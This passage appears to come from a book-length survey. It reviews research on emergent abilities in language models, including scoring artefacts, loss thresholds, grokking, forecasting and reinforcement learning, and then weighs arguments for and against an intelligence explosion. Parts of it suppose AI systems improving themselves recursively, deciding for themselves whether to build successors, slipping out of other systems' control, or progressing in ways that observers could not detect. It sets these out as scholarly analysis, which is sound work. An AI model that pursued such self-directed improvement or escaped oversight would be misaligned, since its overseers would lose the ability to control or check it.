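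Wei and colleagues thought the model size needed for an ability could change. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Following written instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion weights, but other researchers soon achieved it with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues also warned that some abilities might never emerge, and that others might level off below a useful standard. The largest models of 2022 still failed at dozens of tasks, including chess and difficult mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 later reached high scores in competition mathematics through reinforcement learning, which did not change the model's size.

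The curves also contain few points. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 1 per cent with six billion weights, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. Nothing was tested between the last two sizes, so these scores don't show whether the rise was abrupt or spread over the thirteenfold increase in size.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced most of the reported jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be correct, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance for one token raised to the tenth power.

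| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Each row improves on the one before by the same amount per token. The whole-answer score barely moves at first, and then the last step, from 0.80 to 0.95, lifts it from about 11 to 60 per cent. In terms of loss, the chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so for an answer of L tokens:

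whole-answer accuracy ≈ e^(−L × loss)

A smooth fall in loss can therefore look like a sudden jump in accuracy, and the jump comes later for longer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not independent, but the curves they get by assuming independence look much like the published ones.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

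Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect, because they count only the option that the model rates highest. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20 per cent and a wrong one 35 per cent. If the right option rises to 30 per cent and the wrong one stays at 35, the score is still zero. Once the right option passes 35 per cent, the model gets full marks.

To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues asked GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match with the correct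 answer and multiple-choice marking. They also made image-recognition networks that had been improving smoothly seem to gain an ability suddenly, by requiring them to classify several images in a row without a mistake.

The GPT-3 experiment is the stronger evidence because it scored the same model answers in a different way. The 92 per cent figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two measures, since many of the jumps would appear on widely used measures under any theory. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were illusions, and wrote that their work does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

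Strict scoring is also sometimes appropriate, because a program with one wrong symbol may not run at all and an experiment with one serious error may be worthless. Suppose that a piece of AI research takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right will finish about 37 per cent of the time, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right will finish about 90 per cent of the time. Users will notice a sudden change in what these agents can do, even if their reliability at each step improved steadily for years.

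The scoring explanation does offer a better chance of predicting the change. But Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, went too far when it concluded in a summary of the work that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Forecasters would have to know which steps a task requires, how mistakes in them combine and how reliability at each step will change. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of their emergent tasks improved even in small models whose scores were flat, but this did not allow them to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

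### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Some jumps remain under a different measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached that loss through size or longer training. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

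The team repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two smooth measures. The probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The second measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options 25 per cent scores 0.75. Brier scores improved before the threshold, but only from above 0.75 towards 0.75. A model can improve in this way by spreading its probabilities more evenly across the options, without getting any better at identifying the correct one.

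Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls towards a floor as models grow, so an ability with a threshold just above the floor would require an enormous model. Under DeepMind's scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.34, halving the distance between the threshold and the floor multiplies the required number of weights by nearly eight. If the threshold is below the floor, a model cannot reach it through size alone. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this team's text and way of dividing it into tokens, and the team does not guarantee that larger models will reach new thresholds.

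Sudden improvement can also happen during the training of a single network. Alethea Power and colleagues described the best-known case in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. In one run, the network had memorised its training examples after about a thousand steps, but it did no better than chance on the test examples until much later, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Du and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to individual skills inside a large language model, although such models usually see too much varied text to memorise most of it.

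Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared small language models that differed only in their random starting weights, with ten models at the larger sizes. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smallest sizes, some models learned to do it and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average. Most published curves show a single model at each size, so they can show a sharp threshold by luck even if the probability of acquiring the ability rises gradually with size.

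These results are compatible with the scoring explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some jumps may be genuine. They describe a proposal by Eric Michaud and colleagues that models learn many small, separate skills and can do a task once they have all the skills it requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents both the sudden jumps and the objection about scoring.

### The objection from complexity science

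Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to calling such abilities emergent. In complexity science, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a new and simpler description. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking individual molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program that works only once its last line is in place also improves abruptly, but it isn't emergent in this sense.

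Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish between systems by where the complexity comes from. When water freezes, simple molecules following simple rules form an ordered crystal, and a single variable, temperature, controls the change. A language model learns structure from an enormous body of human writing, and training adjusts each of its weights individually. "Scale" on a graph stands for all of that text and all of those weights. To show emergence in such a system, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a compact representation that produces the new behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues think the best candidates are cases like a network that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and seemed to have formed an internal representation of the board. However, another study concluded that this network was using many separate rules of thumb.

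Two of the problems behind the label matter more for forecasting AI progress than the label itself. The first is generalisation. Krakauer and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose training data, so a new ability may depend on similar examples that the model has already seen. An ability that rests on memorised examples would not produce the new results that AI research requires. The second problem is efficiency. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for solving many problems with a few compact ideas and little energy, and they compare language models to vast collections of calculators. A system that discovered better training methods by brute force would not count as intelligent by their definition, but it could still speed up AI research. However, if every discovery used a great deal of computing power, the supply of chips would limit how fast AI could improve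 itself.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Developers have had some success at forecasting abilities from smaller models. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. It used the average logarithm of the success rate, a measure on which small models show steady progress. The report also described a trend that did not hold. On a task about judging decisions without the benefit of hindsight, earlier models had become worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

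Forecasting is harder when every existing model still performs no better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller model size. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate the size at which the ability would appear without it. In the best cases, they could predict this for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the ones they tested. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate for spending and for computing power per dollar, that is about a year's warning.

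Researchers can also look inside a network for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random starting points. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The typical warning time was about 15 per cent of the training run.

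Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful even without induction, and prevented ten models from acquiring induction. The component that looks back formed anyway, so the warning was false all ten times. A stricter rule, which required more of the mechanism to be present, gave no false alarms. But the method works only for an ability whose internal precursor researchers already understand, and nobody has identified one for skill at AI research.

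Thresholds in loss might offer a more general warning. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that if researchers could identify the loss at which advanced reasoning or strategic planning tends to emerge, developers could prepare before a training run reached it. Researchers would need models on both sides of the threshold to locate it, so they could not do this for an ability that no model has yet shown.

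### Abilities that come from reinforcement learning

The dispute over emergence closely resembles one about reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues found that, with enough attempts, models could solve the same problems before this training as after it. Newer work identifies the cases in which this is true.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each. This supports Yue's conclusion, but the test was easy because the untrained model succeeded on nearly a quarter of single attempts. When training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent, which the study interprets as a modest improvement in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes evidence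 that the training changes only a few decisions in each answer, at points where the original model was unsure how to continue. Substituting the trained model's choices into the original model's answers at those points recovers most of the trained model's advantage.

Other experiments began with problems the original model could not solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with four billion weights failed on every problem in a family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After training in stages, starting with credit for partly correct programs, it solved all 100 test puzzles. Like the smooth measures of Schaeffer and colleagues, partial credit revealed differences between attempts that would all have scored zero under strict marking.

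The outcome of reinforcement learning seems to depend largely on whether the model already has the component skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models that had learned the separate skills for a task with models that had memorised examples of the whole task. Reinforcement learning taught the first group to combine their skills, and they stayed ahead of their earlier versions even when both had 512 attempts. In the second group, the earlier versions caught up within 32 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) found that having the component skills is not enough. In its experiments, reinforcement learning helped only models that already produced an occasional complete solution, because a model that never succeeds never earns a reward.

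Much of the disagreement about whether these abilities are new arises from how success rates multiply across steps. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely to show up in any practical test. If training raises its success at each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem about 35 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts this kind of change as a new ability, because the complete solution was absent before. Someone who ran the earlier model a million times would expect about six complete solutions, and might say that it already had the ability.

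Reinforcement learning therefore gives developers some control over which abilities appear. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that genuinely new abilities come from combining rewards with something that extends what the model can reach, such as search, tools or new information. Developers who want a model to be good at AI research can train it directly on that work instead of waiting for the skill to emerge as models grow, which makes the skill more likely to appear and its appearance less surprising.

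### From a surprising ability to self-improvement

An unexpected ability shows that forecasts can miss a threshold, but not that any other particular ability will appear. Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which larger models succeeded, so predicting future abilities from their list ignores the tasks on which larger models kept failing. AI research also requires many skills, which models may acquire years apart.

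Uncertainty about thresholds also weakens forecasts that there will be no intelligence explosion. If models can go from guesswork to competence in a single increase in size, poor results from today's models are weak evidence about the next ones. The absence of early signs supports such a forecast only if the tests would have detected them.

The sudden appearance of skill at AI research would not by itself create a feedback loop. Feedback depends on what happens when people use the skill to build another model, not on how suddenly it appears as a model's scale or training changes. GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers, for example, did not make the next model cheaper to train. A model that could improve training methods might make its successor cheaper to train, but the successor might then face harder problems and find less to improve.

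An experiment could connect sudden emergence to recursive self-improvement. A developer would ask models of increasing size to improve the same training procedure, giving each the same computing power, time and human help. Measuring the improvement on a smooth scale, with several models at each size, would show whether the skill appears at a threshold or grows gradually. Tests of AI on research tasks already attempt parts of this. The developer would then use each improved procedure to train a new model, on the same budget as the model that found the improvement, and ask the new model to improve the procedure again. If each new model made a larger percentage improvement than its predecessor in the same time, and this continued over several rounds, self-improvement would be accelerating progress. Even if the ability had first appeared suddenly, progress would be steady if the improvements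 stayed the same size and would slow if they shrank.

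## Whether an intelligence explosion is inevitable, probable or only possible

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Since then, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state the argument precisely enough to check each step, and critics have disputed nearly every step. The best versions of the argument give good reasons to think an intelligence explosion is possible, but judging whether it is probable also requires empirical evidence.

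### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers, whose distinction between weak and strong emergence came up earlier, gave Good's argument its most careful form. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

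1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", which Chalmers defines as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so a close enough simulation of it would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by judging intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that designs better machines changes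 the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't use it to produce ever cleverer children. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make the simulation cleverer than the brain either. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. In 2010 Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Developers now build leading AI systems with machine learning and improve them routinely, so the step to AI+ is better supported than it was then. Rejecting it would require arguing that human intelligence happens to be the limit of what engineers can build.

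### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also states it without the word "intelligence". Let G be a system's score on some ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest score of any system that it could create. The argument needs two assumptions:

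- Humans can create a system that scores δ times as high as they do, where δ is more than 1.
- If one system's G is higher than another's by some factor, its G′ is higher by at least the same factor.

The first machine then scores δ times as high as its human designers and can build a successor that scores δ times as high as itself. After n generations, the score is at least δ^n times the human level. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

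Small departures from proportionality make a large difference, as three hypothetical sequences show:

| Gain in successive generations | Total after 10 generations | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.6 times | 13,800 times |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

When each gain is half the one before, ability never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. In the middle row, ability has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations.

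Chalmers offers little direct evidence that the gains would stay proportionate. His main example is Alan Turing, who was perhaps not a much better designer than the average person but helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes two objections. First, the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and Turing's machines could not design anything. Both objections are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, although they don't show that it is false.

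The thesis also depends on the scale of measurement. If a score doubles in every generation, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. The same machines satisfy the thesis on the first scale and violate it on the second. Chalmers responds that the scale must fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence, but those intuitions come from comparing people and animals, and may be a poor guide to anything far beyond them. A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument complained on the IEET website that the talk left even AI, AI+ and AI++ undefined. Recent models of self-improvement mostly avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently software uses computing power. Ord notes that these models therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out gains in intelligence itself.

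An explosion in programming ability would also matter less if other abilities did not rise with it. Chalmers thinks it is plausible that scientific ability would rise too, but that the link to wisdom or happiness is weaker. The link that matters for self-improvement is between an ability that AI developers can raise and the ability to do AI research.

In a 2012 sequel, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the argument and was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

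### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

The three premises imply only that superintelligence will arrive if nothing prevents it. If something does prevent it, Chalmers thinks the most likely cause is a decision not to proceed. Governments might ban the research, or AI+ systems might see that building successors is against their own interests. Chalmers accepts that a single AI+ that wanted to build successors could be enough to start the process if it came before the others, but says that otherwise other AI+ systems might keep it under control.

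A shortage of computing power is harder to place in the argument. Suppose an AI+ knows how to build a better system but can't get enough chips. One could say that it has the capacity but not the right circumstances, which makes the shortage a defeater and leaves the premises true, or that it lacks the capacity, which makes the third premise false. Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurry. The explosion doesn't happen on either description, so the argument doesn't help in judging whether a shortage would stop it.

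Chalmers uses "soon" to mean "within decades", so his conclusion could come true through steady progress with no acceleration. To get a faster timetable, he adds the assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. He finds a reasonable initial case that several abilities would explode in the absence of defeaters, and says people should take the possibility very seriously.

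### Speed, intelligence and what an observer could detect

Thinking speed and thinking quality are different, and either could explode without the other. In 1996, Yudkowsky sketched a pure speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and human-level AI systems take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals never add up to more than four years, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing this argument. Vinge had already questioned relying on speed alone by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

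Hutter asks who would notice an intelligence explosion, and imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, they notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra power is used to run more programs, each one stays as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and its quality.

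People outside would at first see the programs speed up. They could record events and replay them slowly, but eventually their instruments would be too slow to keep up, and they could measure only general properties, such as heat. Efficiently compressed information also looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside or outside.

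Hutter's argument applies to an isolated society at a very late stage. In the early stages, AI systems would produce software, proofs and experimental results for people who could check them. People can therefore still measure whether AI progress is accelerating now, but Hutter's argument means they need to track results as well as computing speed or the number of AI systems.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. Skill at noughts and crosses does, since a program that never loses can't play any better on a faster computer. For the real world, Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence as average success at achieving goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and an idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, although no real computer could run it. Hutter thinks humans are probably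 far from this maximum but can't rule out that they are close. Even near the maximum, a tiny difference in score might decide who wins a contest.

Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is implausible even if algorithms improve, but offers no estimate to support this. Many later writers disagree and treat software improvements on existing chips as the fastest route to one.

### Replies to proposed bottlenecks

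In the IEET article *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel start from an AI that understands its own design and could work in an AI laboratory. They leave aside whether anyone can build one. They then answer seven possible obstacles to an explosion, most of them from a list by the futurist Anders Sandberg:

| Proposed obstacle | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
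|---|---|
| Lack of money | A working human-level AI would attract investors and competing governments. |
| Slow experiments | More and better researchers would invent faster experiments. |
| Complexity of the software | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
| Scarce hardware | There might be few copies at first, but costs would fall. |
| Limited communication | Research divides into separate tasks, and electronic parts can run much faster than neurons. |
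| Delays set by the speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that a thousandfold speed-up is possible first. |
| A need for quantum computers | There is no evidence for this, and it would only cause a delay. |

Some of these replies depend on others. If the software is too complex to improve, the AI is supposed to develop faster hardware, but that takes physical experiments and factories, which are also among the obstacles. Each reply is convincing on its own, but they are less useful for judging what happens when several obstacles occur together.

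The reply about experiments is the most important for AI research. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the limit on the speed of experiments. But a well-run laboratory spends money on researchers and equipment until an extra dollar on either brings the same benefit, so both can limit progress at once without any coincidence. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 of 25 interviews with AI researchers.

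The intelligence explosion that Loosemore and Goertzel call "probable" also includes outcomes that few people would call an explosion. They mean a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence, even if it took a century. A thousandfold rise over a century works out at about 7 per cent a year, far slower than the threefold annual improvement in AI algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimated.

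### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky's later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), makes the question more precise by treating thinking as an investment. It asks how much extra thinking a system gets back when it uses its thinking to improve how it thinks. Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes fewer than one further split on average and grows if it causes more than one.

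A small difference in how much each gain adds to the next round can determine whether self-improvement levels off or accelerates. Suppose the first round gives one unit of gain, and each unit leads to another 0.9 units in the next round. The gains shrink, and the total never exceeds ten units. If each unit leads to 1.1 units instead, the gains grow, and after 50 further rounds the gain from a single round is more than a hundred times the first.

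Yudkowsky takes human evolution as evidence that improvements in brain design did not quickly run into diminishing returns. Human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans can do far more than four times as much science and engineering. Natural selection made these changes in a few million years without the process itself improving.

Human evolution is useful evidence against the idea that intelligence stops being worth increasing just above the level of an ape. But selection for intelligence may have become stronger as intelligence became more useful, and much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from language and accumulated culture. Human evolution also didn't involve recursive self-improvement, because early humans did not redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky presents the rate of return on investments in intelligence as an open problem.

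### Diminishing returns and the limits of intelligence

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that machines may surpass human intelligence but gives several reasons to doubt that runaway growth would follow. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Each improvement may also bring a smaller gain than the last, as in the bottom row of the table of gains. Finally, intelligence may have limits, just as physics limits how fast anything can travel.

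Walsh adds an argument from the mathematics of computation. For some problems, the number of steps needed for an exact answer doubles each time the problem gets one item larger. A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Even exponential growth in computing power would produce only slow, steady progress on such problems.

Chalmers had already answered the point about limits by arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum. Since then, AI systems have far surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, so human ability is not the maximum everywhere. Walsh's mathematical argument applies to exact solutions in the worst case, but engineers can often use good approximations, such as a delivery route that is short but not proven to be the shortest.

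The objection from diminishing returns is harder to answer. Chalmers calls it perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and replies that even limited gains in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. Walsh gives reasons to expect returns to fall but does not say how fast, and the outcome depends on the rate.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

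François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body, environment and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not keep the octopus alive for long. He also argues that most of what people call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A person who grew up without any of these would be unable to do science, however good their brain. On this view, improving one brain or program achieves little, because its surroundings soon limit what it can do.

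Chollet points out that science is already a self-improving system, because it produces tools and knowledge that scientists use to do more science. But he argues that scientific progress has been roughly linear while the resources going into it have grown exponentially. Each field gets harder, he says, and researchers spend more of their time communicating and learning what others have done.

Yudkowsky replied later in 2017 that an AI needs to succeed only in the real world, which has regular patterns that a mind can learn, and not in every imaginable environment. He also argued that surroundings don't explain everything, since a chimpanzee that grows up among people still doesn't learn to build rockets. He pointed to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which had surpassed the best human Go players by playing against itself, without studying human games. This shows that a system can outdo centuries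 of accumulated human skill in one field. Go is a favourable case, however, because its rules let a program practise in a perfect simulation that takes little computation to run.

Chollet's objection is strongest against a single program that rewrites itself in isolation. Language models already learn from much of what civilisation has written down. AI agents use the same software tools as human programmers, and developers can run thousands of agents together. A self-improvement loop that runs through a whole company already includes the surroundings that Chollet considers essential. The comparison with science still matters, because such a company might also need more and more effort for each advance.

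### Qualities that machines are said to lack

Adriana Braga and Robert Logan argue in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017) that believers in the singularity treat intelligence as only logic and calculation. They think computers lack human qualities such as curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotions, purpose, values, wisdom and humour. If scientific discovery depends on these, a machine could calculate faster than any human and still never have the ideas needed to design its successor.

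Much of the list concerns inner experience, which matters for whether machines have minds but may not matter for whether they can improve AI. A program needs some way to choose worthwhile experiments, but it may not need to feel curious. Developers can give it a purpose by setting a goal and rewarding progress towards it.

Later results contradict Braga and Logan's argument where it implies that computers can't do original intellectual work. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). AI's judgement about which research to pursue has also improved. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempts by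 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, and found it 2.3 times as efficient in using computing power for experiments. Neither result shows that an AI can set the direction of a whole research programme, but they weaken any argument that relies on AI permanently lacking creativity or judgement.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence, and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad states it, is that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence. It therefore needs very strong support, and showing that it is physically possible isn't enough.

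Thorstad adds four reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow component can hold up a whole process, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Bloom and colleagues measured the first of these. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers would not remove it, since the remaining discoveries would be just as hard.

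Thorstad also rejects an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom supposed that AI capability might double every 18 months under roughly constant effort, as computer hardware seemed to have done. That would mean improvements get easier as systems get better. Thorstad correctly objects that chip companies kept up their pace only by hiring ever more researchers, so hardware improvements became harder. AI software may not follow the same pattern, however.

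How much evidence a claim needs depends partly on what one assumes at the start, and accelerations in growth are arguably less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Two earlier accelerations are too few to predict a third, but they suggest that constant growth is not the only reasonable assumption.

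Thorstad's argument that slow components limit the speed of a whole process is much stronger against growth over many orders of magnitude than against a large but limited acceleration. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, the whole process runs ten times as fast. That rules out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would still be enormous.

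Some of the evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power depends on the scale used to measure performance. Thorstad cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in several fields, including chess and Go ratings. But chess uses Elo ratings, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This objection doesn't apply to weather forecasting and protein folding, which Thorstad also cites.

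Thorstad invited supporters to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially. One candidate now is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. This answers part of the challenge, but it does not show that the growth would continue without rising spending on chips and staff, and task length is not the same as general intelligence.

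### What AI researchers think

Surveys give some idea of how convincing AI researchers find the argument. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and compares it with similar surveys from 2016 and 2022. Some respondents (232 in 2016, 386 in 2022 and 299 in 2023) read an argument that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years, and judged how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". In all three surveys, the median answer was "about even", defined as 41 to 60 per cent.

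Other questions asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers:

| Outcome | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
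| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Typical respondents therefore took the argument seriously but did not expect a sudden explosion. All these answers assume that AI has already automated the work, so they are not forecasts of whether or when that will happen. They also concern technology in general, which could speed up less than AI research does.

Researchers' survey answers about the feedback argument hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Their timelines did change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their answers about the feedback argument may have stayed the same because they saw nothing relevant to it in the new systems, or because they had no settled view and chose the middle option.

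There are good reasons for caution about these numbers. Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, although the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that most groups responded at similar rates. Wording also had a large effect. When the 2023 survey asked about machines doing all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast year for an even chance was 2116 instead of 2047.

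Newer interviews show why researchers disagree. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, having invited 182. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 raised technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Employees of leading AI companies tended to see a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail at first hand, and sceptics said companies have to impress investors. The sample was small and not random, so it is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is.

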